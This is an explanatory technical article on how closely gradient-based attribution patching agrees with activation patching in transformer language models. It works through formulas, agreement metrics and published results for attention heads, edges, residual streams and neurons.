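# How well attribution patching agrees with activation patching

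## What the two methods compute and how their agreement is measured

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. In a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, these parts include attention heads, which move information between word positions, and neurons, which process the information at each position. A large model has millions of these components, and only some matter for any one behaviour. Activation patching tests whether a component matters by replacing its activation (the numbers it computes for a given input) with its activation from a different input, rerunning the model, and recording how much the output changes. Attribution patching (AtP) skips these reruns and uses a gradient to estimate the changes for all components together. In large sweeps, AtP takes thousands of times less compute, but its usefulness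 depends on how closely its estimates match the changes that activation patching measures.

### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Indirect object identification (IOI) has become a standard test task for patching methods. In the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the correct continuation is "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of completion in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, the essay that proposed the gradient method, uses the sentence above as the clean prompt. The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the correct continuation becomes "John". The prompts are otherwise identical, so the parts of the model that recognise English, or that expect a name to come next, should do much the same thing on both, and patching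 them should change little.

The comparison also needs an output score, a single number that summarises the behaviour. Nanda uses the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A logit is the raw value the model assigns to a possible next token (a word or piece of a word) before converting these values into probabilities. Across 100,000 IOI sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56 in favour of the right name, and that the model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of cases. On the corrupted prompt, the model gives "John" the higher logit, so Nanda's score is negative.

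*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes activation patching as three runs. A clean run on the clean prompt stores the activations. A corrupted run on the corrupted prompt gives the starting score. The patched run repeats the corrupted prompt, but replaces one component's activation with its stored clean activation and recomputes every later layer from there. The change in score between the corrupted run and the patched run is the component's true effect. Suppose the corrupted score is −3, the clean score is 3, and patching one head brings the score to 0. The head's effect is then 3 points. Zhang and Nanda normalise the effect by dividing it by the difference between the clean and corrupted scores, which gives 0.5. This is less impressive than it sounds because, as Nanda points out, wiping out the model's preference altogether would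 also bring the score to 0.

Researchers often use patching to find a circuit, a small set of components or connections between them (edges) that they think carries out one behaviour of the model. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI, for example, has 26 heads. A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when a researcher patches everything outside the circuit. Measuring it changes many components at once, whereas activation patching and AtP usually score them one at a time. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, caution that accurate scores for single components do not imply a faithful circuit.

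### The gradient estimate

Write a for the component's activation in the run that receives the patch, δ for the difference between the replacement and a, and M for the output score as a function of that one activation, with the rest of the input held fixed. In this notation, which follows Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, activation patching measures

Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

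and attribution patching estimates it as

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

The gradient ∇M(a) contains the slope of the score with respect to each number in the activation. AtP multiplies each slope by the amount the patch would change that number, then adds up the products. The sum is the effect the patch would have if the score kept changing at its initial rate as the activation moved to its patched value. AtP takes less compute than activation patching because backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, computes these slopes for every activation in the model in a single backward pass.

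Attribution patching takes the gradient on the run that receives the patch, before anything in it has changed. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run to see whether that component is enough to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks without the clean one. Nanda's original proposal uses denoising, so it takes the gradient on the corrupted run, while *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses noising and takes it on the clean run.

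The end at which the gradient is taken matters because the slopes at the two ends of the same path can be very different. For example, with all other inputs held fixed, an attention weight is an S-shaped (sigmoid) function of the score that feeds it, steep in the middle and nearly flat close to 0 and 1. Suppose M is this weight. A patch that moves the input from 0 to 5 raises the weight from 0.50 to 0.99, a true effect of 0.49. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so AtP predicts 5 × 0.25 = 1.25, about 2.5 times the true effect. Patching from 5 back to 0 has a true effect of −0.49, but the slope at 5 is only 0.0066, so AtP predicts −0.033, about a fifteenth of the true effect. The slope halfway along, at 2.5, would give 0.35 in one direction and −0.35 in the other, closer to the true effects than either AtP estimate. For this reason, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages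 gradients at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs.

For smooth functions, Zhang and Wang write the error Δ − Δ̂ as ½ δᵀHδ plus a remainder, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of the score's second derivatives at a. Halving the patch halves the estimate but cuts this leading error term to a quarter, so the estimate should be more reliable for smaller patches. That fits Nanda's early observation that AtP does well on the outputs of single heads and badly on the residual stream, the running sum of earlier layers' outputs. The general adequacy of the first-order approximation remains unsettled; *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that Sharkey and colleagues still list it in their 2025 survey of open problems in the field.

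Because AtP is linear, its estimate for an attention layer is the sum of its estimates for the layer's heads, and its estimate for a head over a whole prompt is the sum over token positions. The true effects measured by activation patching need not add, since patching two heads together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. Nanda also extends the formula to edges by multiplying the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) applies attribution patching to edges to find circuits automatically, a method known as edge attribution patching (EAP).

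### What each method costs

Activation patching needs one forward pass (one run of the model) per component, on top of the two unpatched runs. AtP needs two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. The difference hardly matters for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, each patched at every position at once, but it matters a great deal when the components are small or the prompt is long. Nanda gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads. Patching each head separately at each of 100 token positions takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so AtP does the same sweep with the compute of roughly four forward passes, a speedup of about 30,000 times. Kramár and colleagues give a more extreme example from Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model. A prompt of 1,024 tokens involves 2.7 billion neuron nodes, one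 for each neuron at each position, and exhaustive activation patching would need a forward pass for each node. These figures are for one prompt pair, and averaging over a hundred pairs multiplies the compute for both methods by a hundred.

Checking AtP against activation patching requires running activation patching at least once, which takes a lot of compute. Kramár and colleagues tested models of up to 12 billion parameters and ran many of their experiments on single prompt pairs, primarily because the reference measurements were easier to obtain there. Published agreement figures therefore come mostly from settings where exhaustive patching was feasible, which are not the settings where AtP saves the most compute.

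Nanda's essay presents AtP as a way to generate hypotheses quickly, not as a replacement for measurement. A researcher can then measure the highest-scoring components by activation patching, a step that Kramár and colleagues call verification.

### Why the true effect is true only relative to a set-up

Activation patching is the reference in every comparison, but its result depends on choices the researcher makes beforehand, including the direction of patching (noising or denoising). The same component can have a large true effect in one direction and none in the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which two components, A and B, feed a third. If either A or B is enough to produce the behaviour, noising A alone has no effect because B still produces the behaviour, while denoising A alone restores it. If the behaviour requires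 both, noising A alone breaks it, while denoising A alone does not restore it.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much. Zhang and Nanda looked for the three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which copy the right name to the output in Wang and colleagues' circuit. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. When they corrupted the second mention of the subject, as in the John and Mary example, they detected one of the three using the logit difference. When they corrupted the first mention of the subject and the indirect object, they detected all three with almost every variant of the method. Both results are valid because each corruption traces different information through the model.

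The choice of output score can also hide components. GPT-2 small has two heads that work against the right answer, and Zhang and Nanda detected both when they used the logit difference as the score. When they used the probability of the right name, they missed one of them, head 10 in layer 11. That name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, so no patch could lower the average by more than that, and the head's effect of −0.022 fell within the ordinary spread. An AtP estimate that agreed perfectly with this measurement would also have missed the head.

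Even with a well-chosen score, the true effect of patching a component is a net result that includes how other components compensate. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that take over when a name mover head is disabled, which makes the name mover look less important than it is. Activation patching includes this compensation in the effect it measures, so AtP must account for it to estimate that effect accurately.

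Studies of agreement use different metrics. Kramár and colleagues use the negative log probability of the right token, Zhang and Wang use its log probability, and Zhang and colleagues use the logit difference. Kramár and colleagues note that the logit difference might favour AtP because it is linear in the model's final logits. They also average the two quantities differently. For the true effect, they average over prompt pairs and then take the absolute value, but for the AtP score they take absolute values first and then average. A component with an effect of +2 on one pair and −2 on another therefore has a true effect of 0 but an AtP score of 2, even if the gradient estimates are exact. They chose this order for AtP to reduce the chance that estimates with opposite signs cancel and hide an important component. Some of the disagreement in such a comparison therefore comes from the averaging,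 not from the gradient.

### Measures of agreement

The usual measures of how well the estimates match the true effects across components can give quite different impressions of the same data, as an invented example with six components shows.

| Component | True effect | AtP estimate | True rank | AtP rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.15 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.2 | 3 | 2 |
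| D | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.3 | 5 | 4 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.05 | 6 | 6 |

AtP gets five of the components roughly right and all but loses B, the second most important.

The Pearson correlation is the covariance of the two columns divided by the product of their standard deviations. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line. Here it is 0.79, mostly because of A, whose effect and estimate are both far above the rest. Pearson correlation also ignores scale. If every estimate were exactly a tenth of the true effect, the correlation would still be 1.

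Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it depends only on order. Here B drops three places and C, D and E each move up one, which gives a correlation of 0.66. Kendall's rank correlation, written τ, is the number of pairs that both columns put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Of the 15 pairs here, 12 agree and 3 (B with C, B with D, B with E) disagree, so τ is 9/15, or 0.60. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. Zhang and Wang report τ values for attention heads from 0.35 on Pythia-410M to 0.72 on Gemma-2-2B, which correspond to about 68% and 86% of pairs.

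Rank correlations weight every position in the list equally, and in a real model most positions belong to components that do almost nothing. If we add 94 components to the example, all with smaller effects than F and all in the right order, Spearman's coefficient rises from 0.66 to 0.9999 and Kendall's from 0.60 to 0.999, although AtP still misses B by just as much. Rank correlations can also be misleadingly low. If AtP ordered the six original components perfectly and the 94 negligible ones at random, τ would average only about 0.12, even though a researcher who picked the top six would get all of them right.

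Pearson and Spearman correlations can also differ in real data. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) computes both for π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions. In one comparison, the Spearman correlation rises about 2.5-fold while the Pearson correlation hardly changes, which suggests that AtP ranked the layers better but still got the sizes of their effects wrong. Any of the three coefficients can also miss sign errors if a study correlates magnitudes, because an estimate of −3 for a true effect of +3 then counts as perfect.

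Relative error is the size of the error divided by the size of the true effect. It is 20% for A and 95% for B. For F it is 50%, even though the estimate is off by only 0.05, so averages of relative errors over many components with tiny effects mean little. To avoid this problem, Zhang and colleagues divide the sum of all absolute errors by the sum of all absolute true effects, which gives 44% in the example. Zhang and Wang divide the average absolute error on the five components with the largest true effects by the range of the true effects, which gives 17%. Both definitions are reasonable, but they give different results for the same six pairs of numbers, so relative errors from different papers cannot be compared without checking the denominators.

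Top-k overlap is the share of the k components with the largest true effects that are also among the k highest AtP scores. It is the measure closest to how researchers use the scores, which is to pick a shortlist. The true top two are A and B and AtP's top two are A and C, so the overlap is 50%. For k from 1 to 5 it is 100%, 50%, 67%, 75% and 100%, so a single value depends heavily on the choice of k. Overlap also treats every miss alike, so a component that barely misses the list counts the same as B. A method's estimates can also improve considerably without a visible change in overlap. On Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues compared a correction of AtP with using the same compute for verification alone. The correction lowered the average absolute error by 17% to 26%, but the share of the ten largest effects recovered was close to perfect either way.

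B is a false negative, a component with a large true effect whose AtP score is too low for it to be selected. Zhang and Wang describe a real example in GPT-2 small, head 11 in layer 4. This head belongs to Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI, where it copies information about the subject's name to the token that follows it. It ranks 7th by true effect but 27th by AtP, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. With a cut-off at 20 heads, AtP misses this head but still recovered 95% of the reference set, so a high recovery rate does not rule out missing one of the most important heads.

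Nanda argued from the start that false negatives are the errors to worry about, and Kramár and colleagues built their evaluation around them, judging ranks rather than the accuracy of the effect sizes. If AtP scores an unimportant component too highly, verification exposes the mistake with one forward pass. But if AtP scores an important component too low, the researcher won't discover the mistake until they reach that component on the list. In the example, the order of checking is A, C, D, E, B. B, the second most important component, is checked fifth, when only one of the six remains unmeasured and AtP has saved almost no computation.

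## Correlation studies on attention heads and edges in language models

Few studies have computed both attribution patching and activation patching scores for every head or edge in a model, and one of the earliest found weak agreement. Syed and colleagues, who introduced edge attribution patching (EAP), compared the two scores for edges in a four-layer, attention-only transformer on the task of predicting the next argument in a Python docstring. They chose this small model because activation patching on every edge in GPT-2 small would have taken too much compute. A straight-line fit between the scores accounted for 27% of the variance (R² = 0.27). EAP still recovered known circuits at least as well as slower methods overall.

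### What the slope of 0.531 means

The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, and Syed and colleagues concluded that AtP makes edges look about twice as important as they are. The slope does not support this. For an ordinary least-squares line,

slope = r × (s_y / s_x)

where r is the Pearson correlation and s_y and s_x are the standard deviations of the scores on the vertical and horizontal axes. Here r is √0.27, or about 0.52, so the ratio of the standard deviations is 0.531/0.52, or about 1.02. The two sets of scores have almost the same spread. If AtP had simply doubled every effect, its scores would have had twice the spread of the true effects and r would have been 1. The slope is close to one half because the correlation is close to one half.

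Swapping the axes shows the problem. The new line would have a slope of r²/0.531, or about 0.51, and the same reasoning would imply that activation patching overestimates the AtP scores twofold.

The original interpretation of the 0.531 slope also depends on which axis shows the attribution scores. Syed and colleagues describe plotting attribution scores against activation patching scores, which by convention puts attribution on the vertical axis. The slope would then suggest that attribution underestimates the effects. But their captions describe the rightmost point as an outlier whose effect EAP overestimates, so attribution is probably on the horizontal axis. They also cite an unsigned formula for the measured effects and a signed one for the estimates. If the plot mixed the two, that alone would weaken the correlation.

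With attribution on the horizontal axis, the slope can be used to predict true effects from attribution scores. On the fitted line, an edge whose attribution score is 1 point above average has a true effect 0.53 points above average. A researcher who selects edges for their high attribution scores should therefore expect the measured effects to be only about half as far above average. Similarly, edges with large true effects have attribution scores only about half as far above average, so AtP misses some of them. Both kinds of shrinkage can occur even if AtP is on the right scale.

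AtP does overestimate the effects of some individual edges. Syed and colleagues took the rightmost edge on their plot, moved its activation in small steps from the clean value to the corrupted one, and recorded the logit difference at each step. The curve was concave, so its slope fell as the activation moved, and AtP predicted a larger rise than the patch produced. Other outliers had the same shape, and these all began at the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens and positions before the first layer. Syed and colleagues suggest that a blend of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model, so the output responds oddly partway between the clean and corrupted values. R² is sensitive to outliers, so a few embedding edges may account for much of the poor fit.

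*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), a later study of edges, also reports poor estimates from both EAP and EAP-IG. EAP-IG's errors were slightly smaller, but its rankings tended to agree less well with activation patching than EAP's did.

### Attention heads in six models

Zhang and Wang compared attribution patching with activation patching on attention heads in 14 combinations of model and task. Their six models range from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B (9 billion). The tasks are IOI, Greater-Than and factual completion, in which the model predicts the next token of a factual statement. Zhang and Wang corrupted the IOI prompts by swapping names. For the other two tasks, they replaced the token at position 3 with a random token from the model's vocabulary.

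The table shows their results for uncorrected AtP. The top-5 error is the average error on the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The NDCG columns, explained below, cover only the top of the ranking. Zhang and Wang give ranking results for seven of the combinations.

| Task | Model | Heads | Prompts | Top-5 error | τ | NDCG@5 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
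| IOI | GPT-2 small | 144 | 100 | 18% | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 384 | 280 | 22% | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 50 | 15% | – | – | – |
| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 50 | 17% | 0.65 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 50 | 20% | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 144 | 200 | 44% | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-410M | 384 | 200 | 36% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
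| Greater-Than | Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 50 | 7% | – | – | – |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 200 | 20% | – | – | – |
| Factual | Pythia-410M | 384 | 55 | 69% | – | – | – |
| Factual | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 35 | 42% | – | – | – |
| Factual | Gemma-2-2B | 208 | 55 | 52% | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Factual | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 55 | 53% | – | – | – |
| Factual | Gemma-2-9B | 672 | 55 | 61% | – | – | – |

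The prompt counts are for the error figures. Zhang and Wang describe a set of 50 prompts for the IOI ranking experiment, so the errors and rank correlations may come from different data, even within one row.

The lowest error, 7% for Gemma-2-2B on Greater-Than, also needs caution. Zhang and Wang note that this task involves patching a single token that holds a two-digit number, and that Gemma's tokenizer splits such numbers into several tokens. They therefore omit results for most of the other methods on this model and task, but still report a figure for AtP. Without that figure, the errors range from 15% to 69%.

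These percentages probably understate AtP's error. In each of these models, many heads have effects close to zero, so the range of true effects is at least about as large as the largest single effect. Dividing by the range therefore gives a smaller percentage than dividing each error by that head's own effect. An error of 52% means that AtP's estimates for the five most important heads were off, on average, by at least about half the true effect.

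### How AtP can find the top heads and rank the rest poorly

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) comes from search engine evaluation, where the first few results matter most. NDCG@5 uses the five heads with the highest AtP scores, in order. Each head's gain is divided by log₂(i + 1), where i is the head's place in the ranking, so earlier places count for more. NDCG is the sum of these discounted gains divided by the largest sum that any ranking could reach.

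Zhang and Wang's numbers match the simplest choice of gains, which is 1 for a head in the true top five and 0 for any other head. The largest possible sum is then 1 + 0.63 + 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.39 = 2.95. A wrong head in fifth place alone lowers the sum to 2.56 and the NDCG to 0.87, the value for Gemma-2-2B on IOI. Wrong heads in both fourth and fifth place give 0.72, the value for Llama-3.1-8B on IOI. If these are the gains they used, an NDCG@5 of 1.00 means that AtP found the right five heads, in any order, which it did in five of the seven combinations. It found four of the five heads for Gemma-2-2B on IOI and three for Llama-3.1-8B on IOI. Zhang and Wang write that NDCG@5 is at least 0.87 in every setting except Pythia-410M on IOI, which they call pathological, but the Llama result is also below 0.87.

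Pythia-410M on IOI has the lowest τ in the table, 0.35, but a perfect NDCG@5 for AtP. Most of this contrast arises because τ weights all pairs of heads equally, and few pairs include a top-five head. The model's 384 heads form 73,536 pairs, of which only 1,905 (2.6%) include a top-five head. Even if AtP orders all of those pairs correctly, they contribute only 0.026 to τ. For the total to reach 0.35, the remaining 379 heads must have a τ of about 0.33 among themselves, which means that AtP orders about two-thirds of their pairs correctly. The τ of 0.35 therefore reflects almost entirely how well AtP orders the less important heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, just 1% of pairs include a top-five head.

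AtP can also identify the heads with the largest effects despite large errors, if those effects are far enough above the rest. Suppose three heads have true effects of 10, 8 and 6 and every other head has an effect between 0 and 1. If AtP estimated the three at 5, 12 and 3 and got the small effects roughly right, the three would still rank above all the others. The average error on the three would be 4, or 40% of the range, but a researcher who picked the three heads with the highest estimates would pick the right ones.

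Zhang and Wang's median errors suggest that real models behave similarly. In sweeps over factual prompts, the median relative error for a head on one prompt was about 4% in Pythia-410M, 5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7% in Gemma-2-2B. The top-5 errors on factual completion in the same three models were 69%, 42% and 52%. The two measures have different denominators, but the gap is too wide for that to be the main reason. AtP estimated the typical head well, but was much less accurate for the most important heads. This fits the second-order error formula if the important heads are also the ones whose activations change most between prompts, because the leading error grows with the square of the patch's size.

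Averaging over prompts also helps the top of the ranking. Zhang and Wang averaged each head's absolute scores over all prompts before ranking the heads, so an overestimate on one prompt can offset an underestimate on another, and taking absolute values hides sign errors. The results for single prompts are worse. On factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, AtP's top five contained only 47% of the true top five, although the NDCG@5 after averaging was perfect. The 47% must be an average over separate rankings, because the overlap of two lists of five can only be a multiple of 20%. AtP is therefore likely to be less accurate at finding the heads that matter for a single prompt than the NDCG column suggests.

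Averaging cannot remove an error that recurs on every prompt. In a small test on GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues found that four components accounted for 80% of AtP's total error on test prompts, and that each component's error was close to its error on earlier prompts. They found a similar concentration of error in the attention heads of two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On factual completion, they measured the errors of 13% to 18% of the heads on separate prompts. Correcting the averaged estimates for those heads removed 75% to 79% of the error across all heads. However, errors do not always recur. The same procedure increased the error on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 52%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to a biased choice of which heads to measure.

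AtP can make serious ranking errors even after averaging. On IOI, it ranks head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small 27th, but the head's true rank is 7th. This is hard to reconcile with the NDCG@10 of 1.00 in the table for the same model and task, since AtP cannot have found all ten of the top heads if it ranked one of them 27th. Zhang and Wang's two analyses probably used different prompts or combined them differently. The top of an AtP ranking evidently depends on such choices, even for one model and one task.

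### Which tasks agree best

The ranking of tasks depends on the measure. By top-5 error, attribution patching agrees with activation patching best on IOI and worst on factual completion. The error averages 18% across the five models tested on IOI and 55% across the five tested on factual completion. Four models, each from a different developer, were tested on both tasks, and each had a factual completion error between 2.7 and 3.1 times its IOI error.

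Kendall's τ reverses the order of the tasks. GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M both have a higher τ on Greater-Than than on IOI, and Gemma-2-2B has a higher τ on factual completion than on IOI. In all three models, the task with the better overall ranking, as measured by τ, has the larger error on the top five heads. Factual completion in Gemma-2-2B has the highest τ in the table, 0.72, and the lowest NDCG@10, which corresponds to three wrong heads in the top ten.

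The corruptions may explain this pattern. Swapping names in an IOI sentence leaves most of the model's processing unchanged, so most heads have effects near zero and their ranking is largely arbitrary. A random token in the middle of a sentence probably affects many more heads. More of the ranking then reflects real differences, which raises τ, but the patches are also larger, which increases the errors. No published experiment tests this explanation directly.

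The corruptions also make it hard to tell whether the tasks themselves cause the differences, because only IOI uses name swaps. Zhang and Wang give the Greater-Than prompts the form "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17", where XX stands for two digits. Position 3 holds "lasted" or "from", depending on how one counts, and the year comes later. If they did replace the token at that position, the patches would mainly measure the model's response to a damaged sentence rather than its comparison of two years. The note about two-digit numbers suggests that they may have replaced the year instead.

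Zhang and Wang varied the corruption while keeping the model and task the same, but they report these results as median errors over all components and prompts. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the median error was 4.9% when the replacement activations came from another prompt and 13.2% when they were zeros. In Pythia-410M, activations from another prompt gave the larger median, 13.3% against 9.4% for zeros. In Gemma-2-2B, the median was 7.4% for random tokens, 16.1% for activations from another prompt and 18.3% for zeros. The choice of corruption can change the typical error by a factor of two or more, but no corruption is consistently the worst. Random tokens had the lowest median in Gemma-2-2B, which is some evidence against the idea that they alone cause the large errors on factual completion. A direct test would compare the errors from several corruptions on the most important heads.

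Theory has not predicted the difficult cases very well either. Zhang and Wang chose three combinations of model and task for their most detailed tests, based on how strongly they expected the output score to curve along the path of the patch. They expected high error for Pythia-410M on IOI, low error for GPT-2 small on IOI, and intermediate error for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion. AtP's top-5 errors were 22%, 18% and 52% respectively, so the Gemma combination was by far the hardest for AtP. The Pythia combination does stand out in another way, because adding the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ to AtP's estimate in a single step more than doubles the error there.

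### Whether larger models agree less

The errors Zhang and Wang report show no clear trend with model size. On IOI, the rank correlation between a model's number of parameters and its top-5 error is −0.1 across five models, and on factual completion it is 0. On Greater-Than, larger models seem to have smaller errors, but there are only four data points, including the doubtful Gemma figure. In the only comparison within a model family, the factual error rises from 52% in Gemma-2-2B to 61% in Gemma-2-9B. With so few models, and with families that differ in architecture and training data, a moderate effect of size could easily go unnoticed.

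The number of heads may matter more for τ than the number of parameters. On IOI, the two models with the fewest heads, GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, have τ values of 0.57 and 0.65, while Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B have 0.35 and 0.41. Pythia-410M has about a fifth as many parameters as Gemma-2-2B but nearly twice as many heads. A longer list of heads with negligible effects would lower τ without making AtP less useful for finding the important heads.

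The best evidence on this point comes from a much larger model. In *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) compared attention heads with recordings of human brain activity and also tested which heads mattered for the models' answers. The models were given three solved examples and then had to supply the next item in a sequence with an abstract pattern, such as AAABAAA, with words or symbols in place of the letters. For the corrupted prompts, they randomised the part of each sequence that revealed the pattern. They then replaced a head's output in the corrupted run with its average output over the clean prompts, and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer.

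Across all 5,120 heads of Llama-3.1-70B, attribution patching (AtP) and activation patching had a Pearson correlation of 0.983 but a Spearman correlation of only 0.60. AtP's top 20 heads included 19 of the top 20 by activation patching, and its top 50 included 45 of the top 50. The overlap for the top 150 was 91%. For normally distributed scores, a Spearman correlation of 0.60 would correspond to a Kendall's τ of about 0.42, almost the same as the 0.41 for Llama-3.1-8B on IOI. This conversion is rough because head effects are far from normally distributed, but it doesn't suggest that AtP ranks heads less reliably in the larger model.

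This result matches Zhang and Wang's finding that the top of the ranking is accurate even though the full ranking is mediocre. The model here is almost nine times the size of their largest Llama, and the task, corruption and output score are also different. The agreement on the top 20 heads is more convincing than a perfect NDCG@5, because those heads are just 0.4% of the total and 20 heads chosen at random would almost always include none of them.

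However, the set-up may have favoured AtP. Pinier and colleagues based their AtP scores on each head's output at the final token of the prompt only. In these models, a token's activations cannot affect earlier tokens, so a change at the final token passes only through that token's remaining layers. A patch at an earlier token can also change how later tokens attend to that token, so the linear estimate has more ways to fail. Pinier and colleagues then used AtP instead of activation patching in their other 16 models, but they caution that one validation does not establish the same accuracy in all of them, and that the two methods' complete rankings are not interchangeable even in Llama-3.1-70B.

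Their Pearson correlation is also far higher than the 0.52 that Syed and colleagues' R² implies for edges in a four-layer model. Model size doesn't explain the gap, since the model with the better agreement has 80 layers. The type of component might. An edge that feeds a head's query or key, the two vectors that determine where the head attends, can affect the output only by changing attention weights, which respond to their inputs along an S-shaped curve. A head's output has many routes to the final score, including a direct one through the residual stream. The two studies also use different tasks, corruptions and output scores, so comparing them can't show how much of the gap comes from the type of component.

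*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of model size more cleanly by keeping the task and the patching method the same across eight models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, including three sizes of GPT-2. It used 100 pairs of IOI prompts and patched the outputs of whole attention layers instead of single heads, along with MLP outputs and the residual stream. Its proposed replacement for AtP improved agreement with activation patching less on the attention outputs than on the other two.

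## Whole layers, sparse features and other kinds of model

Attribution patching usually finds the most important attention heads, but it does less well on some larger components. In an early comparison of the two methods on IOI in GPT-2 small, Nanda found that the estimates were good for heads and for the outputs of most attention layers and MLP layers (which contain the neurons), but bad for the residual stream and the output of the first MLP layer. Nanda showed the agreement in scatter plots without giving a coefficient, and noted that even the bad residual stream estimates gave a rough idea of where the important information was.

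### Why size and layer normalisation matter

Patching the residual stream at one position replaces everything the earlier layers have written there. This is a large change, and the leading error of a linear estimate grows with the square of the change. Layer normalisation makes the problem worse, because the model subtracts the stream's mean and divides by its standard deviation before each attention or MLP layer. A patch therefore changes both the numbers in the stream and the amount by which the model divides them. Whether a patch is small depends on how much else is in the stream. Most heads add only a little, but in the early layers a single layer's output can make up much of the total.

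Suppose, to simplify, that the stream has only two numbers, normalisation divides them by the stream's length, and the score is 5 times the first number after this division. The corrupted stream is (−0.6, 0.8) and the clean stream is (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so the scores are −3 and 3, and the true effect of patching the whole stream is 6. At the corrupted stream, the slope of the score with respect to the first number is 3.2 rather than 5, because raising that number from −0.6 also shortens the stream, which partly offsets the gain. AtP therefore predicts an effect of 3.2 × 1.2 = 3.84, 36% too low. Suppose one head supplies a tenth of the change, moving the first number from −0.6 to −0.48. Patching that head alone raises the score by 0.43, and AtP predicts 0.38, only 10% too low.

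For the first MLP layer, Nanda suggests another cause. In GPT-2 small this layer acts largely as an extension of the token embeddings, and later layers read a token's identity from it. The vocabulary has only about 50,000 tokens, so the layer's outputs are probably more discrete than continuous. A linear estimate assumes that moving a little way from the output for "John" towards the output for "Mary" has a proportionate effect, which seems unlikely here. This matches Syed and colleagues' explanation for their outlying edges.

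### Errors by type of component

Zhang and Wang measured the median error for several types of component, mostly on factual prompts with one token replaced at random. The last column shows the error after they added the second-order term to the estimate.

| Component | Model | Measurements | AtP error | Second-order error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 20,993 | 4.1% | 1.1% |
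| Attention heads | GPT-2 small | 5,760 | 5.1% | 1.3% |
| Attention heads | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11,680 | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| Attention heads | Gemma-2-2B | 19,749 | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Neurons before activation function | GPT-2 small | 4,320 | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| Neurons before activation function | Pythia-410M | 5,871 | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| Neurons before activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 27,393 | 35.4% | 15.6% |
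| Neurons after activation function | Pythia-410M | 2,943 | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Neurons after activation function | Pythia-2.8B | 27,393 | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 small | 240 | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| Residual stream | Pythia-410M | 480 | 45.4% | 13.6% |
| MLP layer output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 980 | 45.6% | 15.7% |

The residual stream errors support Nanda's observation. They also suggest that most of the error on large components is smooth curvature, since the second-order term removes about two-thirds of it. But the gap between heads and residual streams arises partly because most heads hardly affect the output, so the median head is unimportant, whereas the residual stream carries everything the model has computed so far. The low median errors for heads therefore don't show that AtP is accurate for the heads that matter, where its errors are much larger.

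Component size cannot explain the errors on neurons. A neuron is a single number, the smallest component in the table, yet the error is about 35% for its input and 4% to 6% for its output. The activation function is a curve that turns the input into the output, so replacing either one with its value from another prompt has the same true effect. For the same neurons and prompts, any difference in error must therefore come from the activation function.

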